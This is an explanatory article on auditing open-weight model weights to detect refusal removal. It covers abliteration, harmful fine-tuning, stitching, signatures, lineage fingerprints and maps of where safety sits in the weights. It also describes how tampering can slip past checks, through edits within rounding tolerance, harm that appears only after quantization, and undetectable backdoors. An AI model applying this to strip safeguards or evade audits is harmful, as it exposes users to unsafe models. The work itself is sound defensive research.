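# Detecting and preventing the removal of safety behaviour by auditing a model's weights

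## What is edited, and what an auditor can look at

Auditing a language model's weights means inspecting the stored numbers that determine how the model behaves, instead of only reading what it writes. One purpose is to find out whether somebody has removed refusal, the model's trained behaviour of declining harmful requests. Such removal is mostly a problem for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download them, change them and pass the result on.

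### Weights, activations and refusal

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of several thousand numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights). Each layer multiplies the list by tables of weights, called matrices, and adds the result back to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and the numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The weights are stored in a file and stay the same for every prompt, so an auditor can read them without running the model. Activations change with each prompt, and an auditor has to run the model to see them.

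Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. The model learns to refuse during fine-tuning. Refusal is narrower than safety in general, because a model can give a harmless answer without declining anything. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts both for explicit refusal and with Llama-Guard, a classifier that rates text as safe or unsafe. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 responses, and in 92% of those the model had not refused but Llama-Guard still rated the answer safe. Almost all research on weight audits measures refusal, so its results are only indirectly about harm.

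### How people edit refusal out

Fine-tuning can create refusal or remove it, and a few dozen examples of a model complying with harmful requests can be enough to remove it. Abliteration needs no training. It edits the weights to remove a direction in activation space associated with refusal, building on a finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Pruning sets selected weights to zero. Stitching copies selected weights from an unsafe version of a model into a safe one. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) used it to test where safety information is located. People also merge whole models, blending one stripped of its safety behaviour with another that is better at a skill such as reasoning.

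These edits are "localized" in different senses. Stitching and pruning can leave most weights unchanged. Abliteration changes many weights, but all along the same one or few directions.

### The weight difference

Suppose the auditor has both the model under audit (the candidate) and the original it supposedly came from (the reference). The obvious thing to do is subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

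$$\Delta W = W_{\text{candidate}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

If every entry of ΔW is zero, nobody changed that matrix. If some entries are not zero, their size alone says little, since an ordinary fine-tune for customer service also moves weights around. What audits look at is the structure of the change, and for that they use rank and singular values. Here are two possible differences for a matrix with only two rows and two columns:

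$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries of A and B each add up to 25, so the two edits are equally large. But the second row of A is half of the first, so its output always points along (2, 1), whatever the input. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, so A has rank 1 and B has rank 2. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of its independent directions, from the largest down. They are 5 and 0 for A, and 4 and 3 for B, and their squares also add up to 25 for each matrix.

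The rank-1 energy, written E1, is the share of this total that belongs to the largest singular value:

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

E1 is 25/25, or 1, for A and 16/25, or 0.64, for B. In a real matrix with thousands of rows and columns, an edit spread evenly over all directions would have an E1 close to zero.

A changes all four entries but has the lowest possible rank, while B changes only two entries and has full rank. The number of changed weights therefore doesn't determine the number of changed directions. Abliterating a single direction produces differences like A. Stitching can produce differences more like B, with few changed entries but not necessarily low rank.

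A low rank also doesn't prove tampering. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular and inexpensive form of fine-tuning, trains only a low-rank addition to each matrix, and people use it for many innocent purposes. An auditor may be able to learn more from the main directions of ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) claim in *Watch the Weights* that these directions encode the key capabilities that fine-tuning introduced, and they use them to monitor what a model is doing.

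### Measuring how well an audit works

An audit usually produces a score for each model, and the auditor flags every model that scores above some threshold. The detection rate is the share of stripped models flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless models flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, and an audit that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so either rate means little without the other.

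Researchers often report a third number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stripped model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three stripped models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the stripped model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every model in a new family scored 0.3 higher, the AUROC within that family would stay the same, but a threshold the auditor chose using older families would wrongly flag some harmless models.

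### Three auditors

The first kind of auditor is a platform that receives an upload. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) asks whether a platform can tell, before anyone deploys a model, that its refusal mechanism is gone. The platform has the candidate's weights and can run the model, but it has no training data, and often it has only the uploader's claim about which original the candidate came from. Hurtado therefore assumes an attested reference, an original whose origin is proved independently of the uploader, for instance by the publisher's signature. The computation required also matters. With a single 64 GB workstation, Hurtado fully processed 71 of the 273 models in the study's registry. Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, gained 632,358 new model records in roughly the first half of 2026, or around three thousand a day, according to *A Large-Scale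 Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026).

A company that downloads a model has a smaller job because it only needs to check one model at a time. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) lists four risks for such a company: an attacker replaces the weights distributed under a trusted name, a developer deploys an unsafe variant by mistake, the model is mislabelled, or an insider alters the weights after deployment. The company has the model's files and the name they were distributed under. It can often download the publisher's original too, but the copy it wants to run may have been compressed or converted, in which case the two would not match bit for bit even without tampering.

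A provider that fine-tunes models for customers is in the best position to audit the change. It starts from its own copy of the original and produces the modified weights itself, so it knows ΔW exactly. It can also block changes to chosen parts of the model during training, which neither of the others can do. Lee and colleagues study defenders in this position but assume they never see the customer's training examples. A real provider that receives the training file would know more.

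### How many modified models there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" and found 8,608 repositories (a repository usually holds one model) by 9 September 2025. Together they had at least 43.1 million downloads, comparable to the 38.4 million of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied 80.0% of the time and the unmodified ones 19.2%. Messenger gives the modified models' rate as 74–80%, presumably because the study's preprint put it at 74.1%.

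The count of 8,608 probably somewhat overstates the number of stripped models, because the search terms included "roleplay". A later survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), used a language model to sort its search results and discarded about 30%, leaving 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were compressed copies of such models; the rest were merges and datasets. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool released in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command. There are also plenty of models to strip. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could tamper with every one.

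Both surveys mainly find models whose makers advertise the removal of safety behaviour, for example by putting "abliterated" in the name, so no weight audit is needed to spot them. The audit is meant for models uploaded under names that don't reveal the removal, and no one has a count of those.

Stripped models are rare, which affects how to interpret the error rates above. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* counted 2,942,466 public model records on Hugging Face, so the 12,360 repositories are roughly 0.4% of the total. At that rate, 100,000 uploads would include about 420 stripped models. An audit with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 378 of them, but it would also flag 9,958 harmless models, so only about one flag in 27 would be right. Hurtado proposes that a flag should lead to a review rather than a rejection, and with so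 many false positives it is hard to see how a platform could do anything else.

How much harm a model can do once stripped of its safeguards depends on what it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by multiplying how often a model complies with dangerous requests by how accurately it answers multiple-choice questions on related but harmless material. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the safeguards. The original Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from around 55% for the model with one billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. If compliance reached 95% at both sizes, the product would be about 0.52 for the small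 model and 0.81 for the large one.

Sokhansanj found that modification works about equally well on small and large models. The gap still widens with scale because the edit makes a model comply, and a larger model has more knowledge to reveal. The estimate is only a proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, and it may be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins. They found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5, the only other model family they tested.

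### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Whether someone changed a file and whether the model has lost its refusal are separate questions. A compressed copy of a model differs from the original nearly everywhere and may refuse just as reliably. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 barely refuses even in its original form, which a complete record of file changes would not reveal. Messenger measured its compliance at 95% on 20 harmful prompts, and Lee and colleagues excluded it from their experiments because it refused only 16 to 18% of the harmful prompts they tried.

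A third question is whether the auditor can tell which change removed refusal. One candidate may combine a medical fine-tune, a merge and a deliberate edit, and ΔW is the sum of all three. There may also be no deliberate edit, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues include this case in their toolkit for that reason.

The publisher can try to prevent the removal of safety behaviour by making a model harder to alter before releasing it, and the fine-tuning provider can act while the change is happening. The platform and the downloading company get the model too late to prevent it.

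### The argument for weight audits

The case for inspecting weights rests on three premises:

1. Refusal depends on a small set of weights that an auditor can locate.
2. Anyone who removes refusal must change that set.
3. An auditor can tell such a change from a benign edit, meaning a fine-tune, merge or conversion not meant to alter safety behaviour.

If all three hold, an auditor who inspects the located weights will find out if someone has removed refusal. We call this inspection a localization audit.

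Experiments support the first premise, which is about how trained models work. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of two Llama-2-chat models that matter for safety but not for general ability. These parts made up about 3% of the weights or, counting by directions instead, about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from zero to over 90%, while the models kept most of their other abilities.

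The second premise is stronger. Damage to a small set of weights may be enough to break refusal, but "must" means that no other route exists, including routes nobody has tried yet, so a single clear counterexample would refute it. The third premise is statistical and concerns detection and false positive rates. Whether it holds depends a lot on which benign edits the auditor has to tell apart from harmful ones.

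A similar argument for prevention needs only the first two premises, so it is unaffected if the third is false. If refusal depends on a known set of weights, and nobody can remove it without changing them, then a provider can preserve refusal by freezing those weights during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues point out that each discovery of a part of the model that seems responsible for safety has encouraged people to protect that part. If the second premise is false, the arguments for detection and prevention both fail.

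## Checking a model against a trusted original

The simplest weight audit checks whether a model file is identical to the one the publisher released. It needs none of the three premises above, because the auditor doesn't have to know where refusal is located in the model.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, the file's hash. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces 64 characters, and any change to the file gives a completely different result. The hash of the word "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a 16-gigabyte weight file has the same effect. Two files could in principle have the same SHA-256 hash, but nobody has found such a pair. If the hash of an auditor's copy matches the publisher's hash, the auditor can therefore be practically certain that the files are identical.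 Stitching, pruning and abliteration all change the hash, whether they affect every layer or a single neuron.

If the publisher's hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. Digital signatures solve this problem because only someone with the publisher's private key can produce a signature, which anyone can then check with the matching public key.

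The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a standard for signing models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model, including its settings and its tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens), and signs the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). If any of these files changes, the signature check fails. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a signing service that gives them a short-lived certificate after they log in with an existing account. Sigstore also enters each signature in a public log. According to Google (2025), this rules out attacks in which different users get different versions of the same model.

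A valid signature proves who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the model refuses harmful requests. An authentic copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, for example, still complies with most of them. A signature also doesn't reveal tampering before the signing. In OpenSSF's podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering a saved copy of the model. If the publisher signs the result of such a run, the signature will be valid.

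Anyone can sign a model. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signed each upload under the uploader's identity. An abliterated model would pass verification there as long as its maker uploaded it. The signature would let users confirm that a model under Meta's name came from Meta's account, which helps against impostors, but it would not show whether the model's refusal behaviour was intact.

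### Who signs models

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 and version 1.1 around October 2025. As of July 2026, version 1.2 was due soon. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved its own guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025. NVIDIA seems to be the biggest adopter. It has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* page still calls the feature experimental.

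These signatures cover the files a publisher releases, but many people run other versions of the model. OpenSSF plans to address this in version 2 with attestations, which are signed statements about a model, such as that model B is a quantized copy of model A. The format is still under discussion. One proposal puts each statement on its own line of a single document, but then somebody could delete a line.

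### Why a mismatch proves little

If the hashes differ, the auditor knows only that the files differ, not whether refusal was removed. Fine-tuning, merging or converting a model also changes its hash.

Messenger points out that a file's hash no longer matches the original's once the model has been converted to another format or quantized. Conversion can change the file without changing any weights, so an auditor can hash the numbers in each matrix instead, which would also show which matrices differ. Quantization is harder to deal with because it alters almost every weight. It stores each one in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Quantized copies are also very common, and made up most of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey.

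In principle, an auditor could quantize the signed original again and check whether the result is identical to the candidate. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated how often this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. They could assess 198, and none recorded everything needed to rebuild the file. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but no repository recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings). GGUF has no field for this information.

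The environment matters because it can affect rounding during quantization. The program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a low-bit code for each weight and a shared scale for each block. It picks the scale that reproduces the block most accurately, and the rounding in that calculation depends on how the program was compiled. For instance, some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. This can change the scale slightly, which changes the bytes in the file.

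Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. With only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each matrix, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another. So the problem is mostly record-keeping. They also found a non-default compiler setting that gave identical files on all the platforms they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text (as measured by perplexity).

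A check that accepts small differences as rounding noise is easier to pass, but it can miss tampering of the same size. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model with eight billion, could pass as ordinary variation between environments. A targeted edit to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into numbers, also evaded their statistical test, so they recommend relying on exact rebuilding. Exact rebuilding fails too if someone has prepared the full-precision model so that the harm appears only after quantization. The quantization itself has not been tampered with, so a rebuild reproduces the harmful file.

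Signing the quantized file doesn't help much either, because the person who quantizes a model is usually not the original publisher and can validly sign a tampered copy. Hardware attestation could link the quantized file to the original. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor, can sign a statement about which program ran on which inputs, so an auditor wouldn't need to repeat the quantization. Standards for recording a model's history are less mature than signing. Liu and Tsai discuss a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that would record hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program. The draft also allows for an error tolerance in each layer, and they warn that a targeted edit could stay within it.

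Fine-tunes differ because the auditor usually lacks the training data and so can't rebuild them. Even a complete and accurate record of the training wouldn't show whether refusal is intact, since harmless data can also weaken it.

### Checking a model's lineage

In a lineage check, the auditor tests whether a model descends from a given original by computing a fingerprint that should survive ordinary modification. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, build theirs from the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. They compute this direction in each of the middle 90% of layers, scale each one to length 1 and average them. To compare two models, they take the cosine similarity of the fingerprints, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

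They used 76 derivatives of six original models and identified the right original every time. The similarity scores below come from a broader comparison that includes a seventh original:

| Model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy of the original | 0.966 to 0.993 |
| Original with a LoRA adapter | 0.795 to 0.961 |
| Fine-tune | 0.681 to 0.934 |
| Merge | 0.669 to 0.785 |
| Two models stripped of refusal | 0.475 and 0.502 |
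| Independently trained models | −0.018 to 0.031 |

This looks very good as a lineage check, although two earlier methods that don't use refusal, HuRef and REEF, also identified every model in a smaller comparison. Xu and Sheng also suggest that a drop to around 0.5 can serve as forensic evidence of safety tampering, but this claim has much weaker support. It is based on only two stripped models, both derived from Llama 3, while the only original of that size on the study's list of Llama models is Llama 3.1. Some of the drop may therefore come from the difference between versions.

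Other edits can also lower the score. A pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.29 and 0.34, lower than either stripped model, though nothing in the study indicates that it had stopped refusing. The comparison isn't exact because the pruned model was scored against other derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B instead of the original. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they haven't tested the fingerprint against someone who deliberately tries to alter it.

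A stricter approach is to treat refusal removal as a change of identity. Coslett (2026), in *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure*, examined published models from two families whose refusal had been removed with various tools. The modified models deviated from the originals by 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the threshold for accepting a model as the same one. These multiples are hard to interpret because they depend on how strict the threshold is. Hurtado describes the method as sensitive to deviations in any direction, so a harmless fine-tune might exceed the threshold too. Coslett's company has also applied for patents in this area, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

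### Everything depends on the reference

Every comparison so far assumes that the auditor has the right original, or at least a good one. To test the effect of an honest mistake, Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained base model, which had not yet gone through instruction tuning, instead of with the original chat model. ΔW then contained the instruction tuning as well as the abliteration, and E1 fell from 1.0 to 0.77. The audit still flagged the candidate, because abliteration remained the dominant low-rank part of the difference. An untrustworthy reference, however, voids the audit, because the comparison only shows how the candidate differs from that reference.

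This is why Hurtado requires an attested reference. Hardware-attested training could replace a publisher's signature. Auditing the reference for refusal too would be a second safeguard, but Hurtado hasn't tested this.

I think this is where signatures are most useful for weight audits.

The reference is supposed to be the original, so it should always match the signed original, even though few derived models will. The signature also has to come from the right party. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate, so they rely on NVIDIA to have copied Meta's weights faithfully.

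A lineage check can help a platform choose the reference. Xu and Sheng propose a registry of fingerprints from approved original models. The platform could use such a registry to identify the likely original and fetch a signed copy, without relying on the uploader's claim.

Without a trusted original, the auditor has only the suspect model to examine. Maruseac argues in the podcast that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. A theorem supports him for hidden backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. The theorem concerns models that misbehave only on inputs with a secret trigger, whereas a model that has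 lost its refusal behaviour complies with ordinary harmful requests, so anyone can detect the loss by trying a few.

### Where someone can enforce a check

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends verifying the signature every time someone uses a model, including when it reaches a hub, when a company deploys it and when a developer builds another model from it. In the Kaggle experiment, the hub verified signatures itself and showed users the result. People who don't trust the hub can download the signature and check it on their own computers.

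Most users probably won't check a model's signature if it takes an extra step. NVIDIA's NIM, a software package for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate task for the user. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and JAX, the software most developers use to load models, will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails the check, but in July 2026 this was still only a possibility.

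A provider that hosts fine-tuning has the most control. It can audit the modified model before anyone uses it, and if it never hands over the weights, the customer can't swap in a different version afterwards.

After an audit finds a stripped model, the hub still has to decide what to do about it. Hugging Face hosts openly uncensored models, whatever its written rules. Such a hub could use audits to label models correctly, but it would need a stricter policy before audits led to many removals.

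People who use a model through an online service can't inspect its weights. Even a verified hash of the weights would not cover the system prompt, the content filters or the server that handles the request. *The name is not the model* documents a case in which the decisive safety component was in the server behind a model's advertised name. The case involved one service and 100 trials, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

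None of these checks can stop an owner from running an edited model privately. Someone can download Llama, verify that the copy is Meta's, remove its refusal behaviour and never submit the result for checking. Signatures and audits protect people who want a model that refuses harmful requests but might otherwise get one with that behaviour removed.

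## Where refusal sits in the weights, and what stitching shows

When a candidate fails the hash check, an auditor with a trusted reference can see from the weight difference exactly which weights changed. That list is of little use without a map of the weights that refusal depends on. The first premise of the argument for weight audits is that such a map exists and covers only a small part of the model. Researchers have drawn several, using individual weights, whole layers or directions, but these maps don't agree very well.

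### Three ways to score a weight

Poppi and colleagues define localization as a function that takes a model and some extra material and returns a mask:

$$\gamma = \text{loc}(\theta, \Psi), \qquad \gamma_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, and Ψ is the extra material, such as a second model or a set of example prompts. The mask γ has one entry per weight, which is 1 if the weight matters for safety and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, the function scores every weight's importance and marks the top k%. The methods differ in how they calculate the score.

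The simplest score, Weight-Diff, is the size of a weight's change between the two models. The other two scores use a gradient. The model's loss on a prompt and response is −log p(response | prompt), which is small when the model assigns the response a high probability. The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as a particular weight changes. SNIP, a score that Wei and colleagues took from research on pruning, multiplies the gradient by the weight. This approximates how much setting the weight to zero would change the loss. Safety Information Localization (SIL), which Poppi and colleagues proposed, multiplies the gradient by the change in the weight. This approximates how much that change affected the loss.

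| Score | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-Diff | $\lvert \Delta w_i \rvert$ | Both models |
| SNIP | $\lvert w_i \cdot g_i \rvert$ | One model and a set of examples |
| SIL | $\lvert \Delta w_i \cdot g_i \rvert$ | Both models and a set of examples |

Here g is the gradient, and SNIP and SIL are averages over all the examples. SNIP is SIL with every weight of the second model set to zero.

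The three scores can disagree completely. Here is an invented model with four weights, with each method's highest score in bold:

| Weight | Reference | Candidate | Gradient | Weight-Diff | SNIP | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | **6.0** | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | **1.0** | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.8** |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

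SNIP's top weight hasn't changed at all. Weight-Diff's top weight changed the most, but with hardly any effect on the loss.

Both gradient scores rate each weight separately and rely on a linear approximation of the loss. These simplifications may not hold when millions of weights change together, so a high score is only a prediction, which stitching can test.

### The stitching experiment

Stitching uses the mask to combine two versions of a model:

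$$\theta_{\text{stitched}} = (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{reference}} + \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The stitched model takes the marked weights from the unsafe version and all the others from the reference. If SIL marks one weight in the example above, and the candidate is the unsafe version, the stitched model is (2.0, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0).

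In 2024, Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models, on harmful examples in a single language and tested each model in nine. They measured the violation rate, the share of responses that two separate AI judges both classified as harmful, which measures harm more directly than counting refusals would. Fine-tuning Qwen in English raised its violation rate from 0% to 50.8% on English prompts and from 9.0% to 40.0% on Bengali ones. This suggested that the model uses some of the same weights for safety across languages.

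They then ranked the fine-tuned weights by each of the three scores and stitched growing shares of them into the original models. Violation rates rose under all three rankings, but ranking by SIL required the fewest weights. Stitching in the top 20% by SIL produced violation rates similar to those of the fully fine-tuned models.

The choice of weights mattered as well as the number. When Poppi and colleagues took weights from the same harmful fine-tune but used harmless examples to calculate the scores, the stitched models remained safe. This is probably the study's best evidence that SIL finds something specific to safety. However, 20% of an eight-billion-weight model is 1.6 billion weights, so the experiment is better evidence that safety behaviour is localized than that it occupies a small part of the model.

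Stitching also preserved most of the models' general knowledge. The Qwen model stitched from the English fine-tune scored 69.3% on a multiple-choice test in English, compared with 67.3% for the original. Its score in Bengali fell from 50.5% to 42.0%, but full fine-tuning caused the same drop, so stitching was not the cause.

### Do languages share the same safety weights?

For each fine-tuned model, Poppi and colleagues calculated SIL masks with harmful examples in five languages, then measured what share of one mask also appeared in another. For comparison, they calculated a mask with harmless instructions in the language used for fine-tuning.

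| Masks compared | Qwen-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples in two languages | 50.4–90.5% | 66.7–98.9% |
| Harmful examples in all five languages | 40.7–45.8% | 57.0–97.9% |
| Harmful and harmless examples in one language | 36.1–36.9% | 49.5–52.7% |
| Two random masks | 20% | 20% |

The harmless comparison is much more informative than the random one. All the masks for a given model use the same weight changes, and a weight that moved a lot will tend to score highly whatever the examples are about. That alone can push the overlap above 20%. The overlap between two languages is clearly above the harmless baseline in every case, sometimes far above it. The overlap across all five languages is less impressive. For Llama fine-tuned in French, it was 59.5%, against a baseline of 52.7%. That comparison is somewhat biased against the hypothesis, because a weight has to appear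 in five masks to count in the first figure but only two to count in the second.

The baseline also means that between a third and a half of the "safety" weights would be marked even with examples unrelated to safety.

Stitching only the weights common to all five languages had a weaker effect. For Qwen fine-tuned in English, these weights make up 45.8% of the mask, or about 9% of the model. Stitching them in raised the violation rate on English prompts to 31.7%, compared with 50.8% after full fine-tuning. The effect partly carried over to a version of Llama-3.1 that other developers had adapted to Turkish, which was not among the five languages. There, stitching in the shared weights raised the violation rate on Turkish prompts from 2.9% to 19.4%.

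Later studies also suggest that languages share safety components, but they look at neurons, each of which computes one activation from a whole row of weights. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports a small set of neurons common to several languages. Suppressing them made models less safe in many languages at once, and strengthening them made models safer. *Safety Kernel* (2026) finds the safety neurons for each language separately and uses those common to all the languages. In models that process both images and text, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) finds that safety neurons identified in German work better for French and Spanish than those identified in Chinese. The masks of Poppi and colleagues had a similar pattern. In Qwen fine-tuned in English, the English mask shared 90.5% of its weights with the Italian one but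 only 61.5% with the Arabic one. None of the later studies repeats the stitching experiment, so the 20% figure still depends on one study of two models.

### Smaller sets and whole layers

The set that Wei and colleagues found is much smaller, about 3% of the weights, because they kept only weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary use. They ranked the weights by SNIP scores, which they calculated once with refusals of harmful requests and once with ordinary instructions. They call the selected weights "neurons", although each one is a single weight. When they removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without excluding those that also ranked high for ordinary use, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

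So refusal depends on more than the 3%, which excludes the weights that matter most for refusal because they seem to matter for nearly everything else too. This overlap makes sense, since refusing a harmful request requires understanding it. Wei and colleagues found less overlap between safety and ordinary abilities in the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process each token separately, than in the attention parts, which move information between tokens.

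They also checked whether an auditor could find safety weights by looking for where the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier could make this distinction with over 95% accuracy using any one of more than half of the attention heads (the units that make up the attention layers). But removing the best of these heads broke refusal less effectively than removing the weights from the SNIP comparison, for the same loss in the model's accuracy, so a part of the model can contain information about harm without controlling the response.

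*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) looks at whole layers, a coarser unit. The study compared four chat models' activations for pairs of requests, layer by layer. In the early layers, the activations for a harmless and a malicious request differed about as much as those for two harmless ones. Somewhere in the middle layers, the harmless-malicious pairs began to differ more, and this gap then levelled off. For three of the models, the study also tested versions from before safety training, and these showed no such gap.

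To find the exact boundaries, the researchers strengthened the weights in different ranges of layers and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refused. They called the range with the largest effect the "safety layers". In Llama-2-7b-chat, these were layers 6 to 14, and strengthening them raised refusals from 169 to 297. In Phi-3-mini, they were layers 11 to 15, and refusals rose from 270 to 368.

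There are a few reasons to be cautious about these boundaries. Llama-2's nine safety layers are more than a quarter of the model's 32. When Li and colleagues strengthened layer 5 as well, refusals dropped from 297 to 189. They explain such drops as dilution, because the extra layer contributes nothing to safety, but that is a big effect for one layer, and strengthening it may have disturbed the model in some other way. They also mention that another group, which used pruning to locate the safety layers in Llama-2-chat, found a range that does not overlap with theirs.

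*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion through a more systematic comparison, running several localization methods on ten different safety datasets each. A method that finds the true location of safety should return the same region for every dataset. The study measures agreement by intersection over union, the number of weights the regions share divided by the number that appear in any of them, which is 1 for identical regions. For most settings it was between 0.28 and 0.72. Agreement fell further when weights that also matter for ordinary abilities were removed from the regions, for example from 0.29 to 0.18 for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Wei and colleagues used this kind of separation to get their 3%, in one of the same models.

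Platforms could still share one map by agreeing on a dataset and a method, but that map might be wrong. An edit might affect refusal through weights that the map misses and a different dataset would have marked.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked in five Llama and Qwen models for a safety subspace, meaning a set of directions that safety uses and other abilities don't, and found none. With such a subspace, an auditor could measure how much of an edit falls inside it.

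They started from the difference between each chat model and its version before alignment training. The strongest directions of this difference are the natural candidates for a safety subspace, and several proposed defences rely on them. Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat models on either maths problems or harmful question-and-answer pairs, and calculated what share of each change fell inside the candidate subspace:

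$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\lVert P_k \, \Delta W \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2}$$

P_k keeps only the part of ΔW that lies along the top k directions, and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared entries. If harmful training concentrated its changes in a safety subspace, its share should be higher than the share for maths training. The two shares were about the same, and random directions gave about the same shares too. An auditor could not have used this number to tell the maths models from the harmful ones.

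Changes along the candidate directions did affect behaviour more than changes of the same size along random directions, for maths as well as for harm. Ponkshe and colleagues showed this by keeping only the part of each change that lay inside the subspace and testing the resulting models. They conclude that these directions are simply the ones along which the model learns most effectively.

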